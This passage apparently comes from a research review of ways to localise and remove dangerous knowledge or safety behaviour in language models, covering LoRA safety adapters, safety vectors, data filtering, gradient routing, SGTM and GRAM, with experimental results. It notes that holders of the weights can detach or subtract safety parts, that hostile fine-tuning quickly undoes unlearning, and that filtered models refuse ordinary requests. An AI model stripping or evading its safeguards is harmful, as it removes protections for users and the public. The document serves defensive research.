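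Mou and colleagues saw similarly good results from adding LoRA safety training in rounds. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. The jailbreak success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40% to 33%, then 22%, then 15%, while the knowledge score fell by 0.6 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 18% to 1.5%, and the score for open-ended answers fell from 7.43 to 7.16. Because the rounds were sequential, this doesn't show that adapters trained separately would combine as well. The set of jailbreaks was also fixed, whereas real attackers would respond to each patch.

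Safety vectors add together in the weights, so combining them can make a model refuse too much. If two vectors share the directions that produce refusal, using both at full scale acts like using one at double scale along those directions. With the correction in *Safety at One Shot*, double scale would be well past the point where the model starts refusing ordinary requests. A developer combining vectors would need to lower both scales and test the combination.

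The routed framework avoids interference by applying only one correction adapter to each response, so a draft containing both a slur and instructions for violence gets only one kind of repair. Campbell and colleagues list this as a limitation. Running the router again on the corrected text might catch the second harm, but would require another rewrite.

### Leaving the safety part out

Whoever holds the weights can leave any of these parts out. They can skip loading the file for an adapter or a set of control tokens, show the user the routed framework's draft, or subtract a safety vector. If the specialised model is available without the vector, even the subtraction is unnecessary. None of this needs training data or skill, and the model loses no ability, because the methods were designed not to affect it.

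Someone with the weights can also remove ordinary safety training without much effort. Bhardwaj and colleagues made a safe Llama-2 unsafe with 100 examples, as a step in building their vector. When the safety behaviour is in a detachable part, removing it doesn't take even a short training run. That matters for casual users, who might never fine-tune a model but would delete a file, and makes little difference to a determined attacker. Merging an adapter into the weights before release prevents this easy removal only if the original model is not public.

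The risk from leaving out the safety part also depends on how safe the model is without it. MOSAIC adds rules to Llama models that already refuse seriously harmful requests. Without the tokens, a child might read about betting, but the model would be no more dangerous than the version anyone can download. The reasoning models in the LoRA experiments were much less safe to begin with, so removing their adapters would bring back most of the harmful compliance.

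The best reply to the objection is that most people never have the weights. On a hosted service, users only send and receive text, and the company's software decides which parts to attach, so users can't remove a safety adapter. Detachability is then an advantage, because the company can repair a safety part within hours, or attach a stricter one for a school, without changing the model behind its other products. The reply fails if someone steals the weights, and it depends on the software attaching the right part every time. It also doesn't help an outside developer who wants to add a safety part to a closed model. Campbell and colleagues note that their method needs access to the base model unless the provider offers it as a service.

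Hosting a model prevents users from running it without the safety adapter, but an attached adapter can still fail on a cleverly worded request, as it did for 7.8% of the jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's full knowledge is then available. A detachable safety part is a reasonable choice for a hosted service with moderate risks. For openly released weights, or for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, a developer would do better to make the dangerous knowledge removable instead of the safety behaviour, and release the model without that knowledge.

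## Confining chosen knowledge to removable weights

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has so far resisted attack better than unlearning, but developers have to find the material first, and their labels are never perfect. With gradient routing, the model trains on the dangerous text, but the training procedure directs what it learns from that text into a few chosen weights, which the developer deletes at the end.

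### What filtering achieves and what it throws away

*Deep Ignorance* filtered its pretraining data by removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8.42% of documents. A small classifier could have reviewed these documents first, but the researchers did not use it for pretraining. They trained all their models on 550 billion tokens and found no drop in performance on tests unrelated to biology.

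*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of dangerous documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous (its precision). It attributes the removal of over 8% of the data to such errors, although the 8.42% in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the keyword list alone. In a collection with 1,000 dangerous documents, this classifier would catch 980, miss 20 and flag about 1,250 harmless ones. Flagging fewer documents would spare some of the harmless ones but miss more of the dangerous ones.

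Filtering individual tokens discards less useful text than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports experiments on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the models were not trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaced these tokens with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

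These results depend on good labels. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but that made the models worse at everything. Missed documents may also matter more in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter that misses a fixed share of a growing collection would eventually let through enough of them to influence the model.

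### Gradient routing and absorption

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that works even when some labels are missing. The model processes every passage as usual. During the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, a mask blocks the signal to some parts of the model. The developer chooses the mask based on the passage's topic.

The researchers first tested routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers and steered learning from the forest stories into them. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on other stories. When some forest stories were unlabeled and so treated as ordinary, routing removed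 more knowledge than filtering the labeled stories out of the training data. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Any label that is good enough for routing is also good enough for filtering, so routing is worthwhile only if it also captures knowledge from text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

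1. Labelled examples build useful features in the dedicated weights.
2. Those features also respond to related text without a label, and help the model predict it.
3. The model's errors on that text are then small, so there is little left for the other weights to learn.

A model with two neurons shows the effect. Suppose a forest story makes the dedicated neuron respond with strength 1 and an ordinary neuron with strength 0.2. The output is

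$$1 \times w_{\text{dedicated}} + 0.2 \times w_{\text{ordinary}},$$

and the correct output is 1. With a squared-error loss, each weight changes in proportion to the error times its neuron's response. If both weights start at 0, the error is 1 and an unlabelled story moves the ordinary weight by 0.2 units. If labelled stories have already raised the dedicated weight to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The same story then moves the ordinary weight by 0.02 units and the dedicated weight by 0.1.

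Absorption can also extend to related ideas. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" into one dimension of the model's internal activity. Unrouted tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also ended up closely aligned with that dimension.

Absorption works only if the dedicated weights are active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else. Only one expert runs on each story. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, which learned about forests from them, so deleting the forest expert removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

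Their largest test, on a model with 700 million weights, isolated the knowledge less cleanly. They routed 20 tokens, such as those for "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on biology papers relevant to weapons by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The damage became selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text. After the researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology papers, its loss on such papers was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for web text.

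### Selective Gradient Masking step by step

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in December 2025. Before training, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the dangerous subject, and all other weights are ordinary. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, leaving text it can't classify confidently unlabelled.

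| Text | Dedicated weights | Ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
| Labelled ordinary | Set to zero and not updated | Active and updated |
| Unlabelled | Active and updated | Active and updated |

After training, the developer sets the dedicated weights to zero permanently.

For text labelled dangerous, the model computes the gradients of all its weights as usual, then discards those of the ordinary weights:

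$$\theta_{\text{dedicated}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{dedicated}} - \eta\, g_{\text{dedicated}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{ordinary}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The model trains without its dedicated weights on text labelled ordinary, so deleting those weights later does less damage. For unlabelled text, the method relies on absorption.

The original gradient routing blocks the signal at a layer's activations, which distorts the gradients of earlier layers. It also lets dangerous text update some weights that will stay in the model. SGTM avoids both problems by computing all the gradients before discarding any. When the researchers ran both methods on Wikipedia articles, the original method's final losses only matched those that a simple filter had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

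They also looked for absorption directly, in a model trained to confine Spanish to its dedicated weights. They gave it new English and Spanish stories without masking anything and measured the size of each gradient relative to the weights it would change:

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

Spanish stories mainly updated the dedicated weights, and English stories mainly updated the ordinary ones. Spanish produced much stronger updates to the dedicated weights than English did, but the two languages produced updates of similar size to the ordinary weights. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Their model had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows that absorption can occur once the knowledge is in place, but not how reliably it starts when labels are missing.

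### Removing Spanish as labels go missing

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. They then removed the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories. For comparison, they filtered out the labelled Spanish stories and trained a model on the rest.

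Filtering quickly became ineffective because the model learned from every Spanish story the filter missed. At every rate of missing labels, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering or the original gradient routing did. It also left the model slightly worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the labels missing, the SGTM model's final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

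The paper measures leakage by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to become equally good at it:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

With a fifth of the labels missing, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After its removable weights were deleted, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing. It also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but these models are far smaller than any that could help with a weapon.

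Spanish is an easy subject to isolate because it has its own vocabulary and grammar. Biology has no such boundary.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers didn't hide any labels this time, but many articles outside the biology category contain some biology.

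The researchers converted each final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 95% less compute, so a high penalty is desirable on biology text but not on other text. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in hostile fine-tuning before it matched the unfiltered model. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is applied after a model has been trained, and scrambles its internal activity on forbidden text while trying to preserve it on other text.

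| Method | Penalty: biology (%) | Penalty: medicine, chemistry, environment (%) | Penalty: general knowledge (%) | Biology tokens to regain the knowledge (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 6 | 92 |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 |

(The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6% in some places and 5% in others.)

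Filtering is clearly better than SGTM for general knowledge. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the unfiltered model, so they trained on more history, geography and culture in place of the biology, and ended up better at these subjects than the unfiltered model. SGTM uses some of its compute to learn material that the developer will later delete.

At any given loss on other subjects, SGTM has a higher loss on biology, so *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that it offers the better trade-off. But a developer with a fixed budget cares about the final model, and the weak filter loses far less knowledge of medicine and chemistry than SGTM, while its biology is only slightly easier to restore. SGTM compares better with the strict filter, since it resists fine-tuning equally well and keeps more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Its advantage over filtering should grow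 as labels get worse, as it did with Spanish.

Both approaches are much more durable than unlearning. The protection from RMU, an unlearning method, was gone after 50 fine-tuning steps, while SGTM's lasted for 350. In the token-filtering experiments, restoring medical knowledge to a model with 1.8 billion weights took 13 times as many tokens after the stricter form of filtering as after RMU. RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering as the models grew.

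The Wikipedia experiments measured only loss on text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous ability, so nobody knows whether a 99% penalty would stop a large model from giving useful help. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion weights. But it routes what a model learns into adapters on a frozen, pretrained model, so it doesn't test whether knowledge stays confined during pretraining.

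In principle, SGTM also produces two models from one training run, a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. With the standard settings, however, even the full version, before any deletion, had an 85% penalty on biology, because so few weights had been free to learn from the biology articles. Looser settings with more dedicated neurons cut this penalty to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%. The full version was therefore more useful, but the reduced version kept more biology knowledge than it did with the standard settings. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) addresses this problem with a method called GRAM, which gives each of several sensitive subjects its own removable weights.

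### Isolating millions of separate sources

SGTM needs a separate set of weights for every subject, which is impractical if a developer may have to remove any one of several million documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let the sets overlap. They divide each layer's feed-forward neurons into a backbone, which is always active, and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as one article, switches on its own small selection from the pool. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks the neurons, so the same title always gives the same selection.

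Whether a fact is stored in the sinks or the backbone depends largely on how many articles mention it, and the facts don't need to be labeled. Suppose only one article mentions a fact. Each time that article comes up, the backbone neurons learn a little of the fact, but training on other articles then changes them again. The article's sink neurons are active for few other articles, so they keep more of what they learn. Once they can predict the fact, training puts little pressure on the backbone to store it. Facts that occur in many articles do accumulate in the backbone.

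Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. It had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, with 100 sink neurons active for each article. To "unlearn" an article, they ran the model with the sink neurons assigned to the most similar other article. They tested facts with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. The model lost most facts found only in the chosen article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged recall of both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

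The researchers trained a second model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the books' sinks off, the model matched one that had never been trained on the books, including under adversarial prompts and during fine-tuning on part of their text. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps.

The design averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But both models are weak, and they scored little better than guessing on one of the benchmarks, which has two options per question, so the comparison could miss a real loss in performance.

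Switching to another article's neurons leaves the knowledge in the weights, so, like a detachable safety part, it protects only a hosted model. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could set a source's sink neurons to zero permanently, but their experiments tested only the switch. The random selections would make repeated deletion costly. Each deletion removes 1/80 of the pool, and since the selections overlap only by chance, the share left after $k$ deletions is about

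$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{80}\right)^k.$$

After 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone, along with half of the sink neurons for the average remaining article.

The design also suits copyright and privacy requests better than weapons knowledge, because it is meant to keep whatever several sources share. If 50 papers describe the same dangerous technique and each counts as its own source, the technique will tend to end up in the backbone, where switching off one paper's weights won't remove it. A developer would have to group the papers into one source before training, as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books, and that again depends on finding them all. Removing a group that nobody defined in advance remains an open problem.

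### Knowledge that harmful and useful tasks share

Better labels wouldn't change the fact that some knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon both need to know how viruses enter cells. Removing that knowledge makes the model less useful in medicine, but if the developer removes only the final, weapon-specific steps, a capable model might work them out from what remains. Cloud and colleagues make this last argument against narrow filtering. They also accept that removing an ability may unavoidably harm other abilities that depend on it, and claim only that gradient routing could make this tradeoff more efficient.

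In the Wikipedia results, even the weak filter, which left every medical and chemistry article in place, made the model somewhat worse at those subjects. SGTM's 38% penalty on them probably comes partly from losing biology, which helps a model predict medical text, and partly from the method itself. Separating the two effects would require training a model on text with every trace of biology removed and everything else intact, and no classifier can produce such text.

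Some shared abilities, such as reading comprehension, are too general to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still find the answers in the text. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, prevented models from using the abstracts this way. But used alone, it soon failed under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which the filtered models withstood. The two defences therefore complement each other, though neither, alone or together, survived an attack that combined hostile fine-tuning with the abstracts. The SGTM researchers expect their models to be just as able to use harmful information supplied in a prompt.

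The same weakness has a use on a hosted service. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. The model could then help them without having the knowledge in its weights.

### Missing knowledge does not give a model good aims

Deleting a model's knowledge of virology doesn't make it honest or unwilling to do harm. The model would still try to answer questions about virology, and it could still write a threatening letter, which takes no specialist knowledge.

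*Deep Ignorance* distinguishes a model's knowledge from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can keep them out, but a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. The researchers hypothesise that this difference explains why two earlier projects, which filtered out toxic and other harmful text, produced models that were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Those models may have needed examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

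A model's ignorance can also cause harm. When asked about dry lips, one model trained without medical tokens replied that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would want it to decline such questions, which takes further training. In the token-filtering study, models trained with the stricter form of filtering refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

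The researchers suggest that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, this would also limit how finely a developer can control the model. The filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A hospital that wanted a model to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease would need one that had learned something about both.

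## One pretrained model with several sets of abilities

SGTM yields only two models from one training run, one with knowledge of the dangerous subject and one without it. A company whose customers include a vaccine laboratory, a security firm and a school needs more versions. It could train a separate model for each customer on differently filtered data, but this would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all these versions from a single pretraining run.

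Each version has its own capability profile, the set of abilities switched on in one deployment. Companies already vet some users before giving them access to stronger models, but they grant access to the whole model, so a vetted virologist also gets access to the model's cyberattack skills. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* applies the computer security principle of least privilege, which gives people only the permissions their task requires.

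### How the modules learn

GRAM starts with an untrained language model and widens the feed-forward network in every layer. The large core network, $E_1$, always runs. Beside it are smaller networks $E_2, \dots, E_N$, one for each sensitive subject, and these are the removable modules. For an input $h_{\text{in}}$, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

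where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. During training, the label on the text determines the values of $m_i$, and afterwards the operator's software does. All the other weights, including those in the attention layers, are shared.

Training uses two kinds of batch:

- An auxiliary batch contains text from one sensitive subject. The core and that subject's module both run, so the module can build on general knowledge. The module always learns from the batch, but the shared weights learn from it only with a probability called the auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$.
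- A core batch contains ordinary text, and the shared weights always learn from it. With a probability called core robustness, $p_{\text{cr}}$, the software also switches on one module at random, and that module learns from the batch too.

Suppose there are four modules, with $p_{\text{as}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{cr}} = 0.2$. Every virology batch updates the virology module, and about half also update the shared weights. About 20% of ordinary batches run with a module switched on, or roughly 5% for each module. A third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often training draws text from each sensitive subject. If the developer raises it, training draws less ordinary text, so total computation stays the same.

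Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the shared weights as frozen whenever the model reads sensitive text, which would correspond to $p_{\text{as}} = 0$. The main experiments used values of 0.3 and 0.5, so the shared weights did learn something from that text.

GRAM's closest predecessor is DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cloud and colleagues found that DEMix could not absorb unlabelled text. DEMix gives each subject an expert of the same size and has no core network that runs on every input, so an expert for a rare subject has to learn basic grammar from its own small share of the data. GRAM has such a core network, so its modules don't need to learn grammar separately.

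### Sixteen profiles from four modules

After training, the operator's software keeps the core, switches on the modules that a user is allowed to have and sets the others to zero. With four modules, each either on or off, the number of profiles is

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2^4 = 16.$$

Four modules give sixteen profiles, ranging from none switched on to all four. The school would get the profile with none, the vaccine laboratory would get virology, and a government agency that studies attacks on hospitals might get virology and cybersecurity. Producing all sixteen by filtering the training data would take sixteen training runs. Each extra module doubles the number of profiles, so ten modules would give 1,024.

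A module can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its subject rose steadily as the number increased, while performance on ordinary text hardly changed. An operator could in principle give students in a university course a model with weaker virology abilities than the one a research laboratory gets. But nobody has established what a model with a half-strength module can and can't help a user do, so the setting would be hard to justify as a safety limit.

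### Measuring ability by training time

The GRAM experiments measure ability by loss. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes much more training late in a run than early on. The researchers therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that a reference model had completed when it reached the same loss as the tested model. The reference is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data.

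Suppose the reference model's loss on virology text after $s$ steps is

$$L(s) = 2 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},$$

and its training ends at $s = 100$, with a loss of 2.1. The tested model has a loss of 2.125. The reference reached that loss when $1/\sqrt{s} = 0.125$, which gives $\sqrt{s} = 8$ and $s = 64$. The compute ratio is

$$\frac{64}{100} = 0.64.$$

The 0.025 gap in loss corresponds to 36 steps here. Earlier in training, the reference model improved by the same amount, from 2.225 to 2.2, in about five steps.

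For the real models, the researchers fitted a curve to about 100 measurements taken during the reference model's training. Their curve is $A(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$, with no constant like the 2 in the example. A model that beats the reference gets a ratio above 1, which is an extrapolation, since the reference never trained for that long. The ideal is a ratio of at least 1 on ordinary text and retained subjects and 0 on forgotten ones. (In the terms of the SGTM experiments, a ratio of 0.64 is a compute penalty of 36%.)

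Letting the shared weights learn from sensitive text makes a better model but weakens the separation. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on forgotten topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A little fine-tuning meant to recover the forgotten topics then raised their ratio to 0.97, leaving almost none of the removal's effect.

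Intermediate values of core robustness ($p_{\text{cr}}$) worked best. With $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$, the model scored 0.98 on ordinary stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on ordinary text. With $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, the core came to depend on having a module on, and its score with every module off dropped to 0.79. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 gave scores of about 0.93 both with and without a module.

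### Removing topics from children's stories

The first full test used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics each had their own module: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 formed the core data. The model had 26 million weights. The researchers made the core network slightly narrower than the reference model so that the core and one module together matched its size.

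The researchers compared GRAM with DEMix and four other methods. Filtering trains a separate model for each profile. Two "branching" methods train one model on the core data, then specialise it in one topic at a time, either through a LoRA adapter or by fine-tuning a whole copy. Both mix core data into the fine-tuning. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains the finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it reads forbidden text, while keeping its normal predictions on other text.

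The table gives average compute ratios over three training runs. The last column gives the ratios for the forgotten topics after 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 passages from each topic.

| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
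| Full-copy branching | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 on a forgotten topic matches filtering's 0.78, which is about the best that removal can do here without harming the rest of the model. The ratio stays this high because children's stories share so much language that a model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. A lower ratio isn't always better, since it can reflect a weaker model overall. DEMix has the lowest score on forgotten topics because it learned little about any topic, and some of LoRA's apparent advantage in forgetting may come from its weaker core.

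MaxEnt repeated the pattern that RMU showed in the Wikipedia experiments. It lowered the score on the topics meant to be forgotten only to 0.84, and brief fine-tuning raised it back to 0.98. The same fine-tuning also raised GRAM's score somewhat, but no more than it did for a model never trained on the topic.

Samples of the models' writing show the removal more directly. The researchers gave each model the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The second story is as coherent as the first, as a developer would want from a model that lacks one subject.

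The researchers also increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them fixed. This weakened the separation somewhat but did not eliminate it. Scores on core stories and retained topics stayed near 0.9 throughout. Scores on forgotten topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, rising modestly with the number of topics, and reached up to 0.84 after fine-tuning.

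### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories contain nothing dangerous, so the second test used real scientific papers and code. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and general papers. They added about 40 million tokens (0.25% of the total) on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

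The general papers served as a control. Research papers have their own layout, headings and citation style. Without any in the core data, a model might have predicted virology papers badly just because it had never seen a research paper. The researchers processed the general and virology papers in the same way, so a gap in how well a model predicted the two should reflect knowledge of the subject.

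On core text, retained subjects and forgotten subjects, GRAM and LoRA branching both gave results close to filtering's. With only its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, compared with about 0.95 for LoRA. SGTM's full version, by contrast, was poor at biology. MaxEnt again suppressed the forgotten subjects, but fine-tuning restored most of what it had suppressed.

GRAM's advantage over filtering is therefore that it needs less computing and storage. Filtering took five training runs to produce five profiles, while GRAM and LoRA each used as much computing as one run. Filtering, full-copy branching and MaxEnt also require the operator to store and serve five complete models. Each GRAM module has 49.2 million weights, so the four modules together add about 200 million to a model of 800 million. A user with access to one subject runs only one module.

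GRAM has no such advantage over LoRA. According to an abstract for a conference version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, an earlier design called GR-MoE preserved abilities better than LoRA. In the July 2026 paper, GRAM and LoRA are about equal in the main test. The researchers note that the conditions favoured LoRA, since each adapter had little text to learn and saw it in a short fine-tuning phase. Low-rank adapters may lack the capacity for larger subjects. The adapters in this test already had a rank of about 128, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed a rank of only 1 to teach models to refuse.

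LoRA branching is also simpler. It uses ordinary training software, and the developer can add an adapter for a new subject without repeating pretraining, as long as the base model never learned that subject. With GRAM, the developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining starts. GRAM is worth the extra work only if it does something that LoRA can't.

### Where GRAM does better than LoRA

The first of two such cases in the experiments is a user who needs several subjects at once. GRAM predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas adding all four LoRA adapters together lowered the scores in every category, including ordinary text. GRAM's result is surprising because it never runs more than one module at a time during training. Peng and colleagues had seen control tokens for separate safety rules fail when they switched on several that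 had not been trained together.

The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine so well. The shape of the modules doesn't seem to explain the difference between the methods. In models with 100 million weights, GRAM built from LoRA adapters behaved much like ordinary GRAM, and branching with small feed-forward networks behaved much like branching with LoRA. However, that experiment covered only retained and forgotten subjects, not combinations. GRAM's modules may combine well because its shared weights keep training along with them, so all the parts adapt to each other, whereas LoRA's adapters each adjust separately to a frozen base.

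The paper compares virology alone with all four subjects together. With the five profiles in the main test, this brings the number tested to six of the sixteen. The ten profiles with two or three modules will probably work as well, but a company that sold access to them would have to test each one.

To test the other case, missing labels, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA branching had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so their shared weights learned virology from every unlabelled virology paper. GRAM ran all its modules on unlabelled text and trained both the modules and the shared weights on it.

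| Method, with half the labels missing | Core text | Forgotten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branching | about the same as filtering | 0.85 |

GRAM's lead is consistent with the absorption effect found in earlier work on gradient routing, but the researchers did not measure absorption directly, and they had to shrink the modules and the core to get good results. The models' core scores also do not show that they were trained better than they would have been with complete labels. A perfectly filtered model scored 0.92 on core text, probably because it was not trained on the general knowledge in the sensitive papers.

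This is the strongest result in GRAM's favour, because no developer will have perfect labels for trillions of tokens. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier's errors are systematic. It would catch papers with "virus" in the title and miss a forum thread where hobbyists discuss the same technique in slang. If the module had learned only from papers, it might not respond to the thread, in which case the core would learn from the thread instead. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists label errors of this kind among the open questions.

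### Does removal hold up in larger models?

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They increased the training data with model size, from about 1 billion to about 100 billion tokens, and kept the sensitive text at 1% of the core data. Every model kept its ability in virology and lost its ability in the other three subjects.

At each size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering, and for all three methods the compute ratio on forgotten subjects fell as models grew. The researchers suggest that the ratio fell because larger models get more of their further improvement from facts specific to each subject. A small model spends most of its training on general language, which it can learn from any text, so leaving out the papers on nuclear physics does it little harm. A large model has already learned general language, and without the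 papers it can't learn the nuclear physics facts that would improve it further.

The ratio compares each model with a reference model of the same size, and the reference also improves with size. The ratio can therefore fall even as larger models get better at the subjects they were supposed to lack, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that this happened. For someone worried about weapons, absolute ability matters more than the ratio. A model that is far behind its own full version could still be ahead of anything available a year earlier.

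Resistance to fine-tuning also seemed to improve with model size, and Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive. The test gives only limited support for this conclusion, because the attacker's data stayed fixed at about half a million tokens per subject. This was more than a fifth of all the text on a subject in the smallest model's full training data, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. The experiment doesn't show how well the protection would hold against an attacker willing to spend more on a more valuable model.

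The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also scored better on virology than the trend predicted. The researchers trace this to how they computed updates. A large batch doesn't fit in a computer's memory, so the software works through it in pieces and adds up their gradients. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces in a batch had to follow the same routing, which weakened what the modules learned. To compensate, the researchers drew the sensitive text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-weight model, they let the pieces follow different routings, which fixed the weakness, but kept drawing the sensitive text at the higher rate.

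A check on models with 200 million weights supports this explanation. Without oversampling, the change in routing raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on forgotten subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore probably affects the retained score and not the evidence for removal, but the researchers did not retrain the 5-billion-weight model to confirm this. They also trained each model of 2 billion weights or more only once, so there is no measure of chance variation at the largest sizes, which matter most for predicting larger models.

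### From predicting text to working as an assistant

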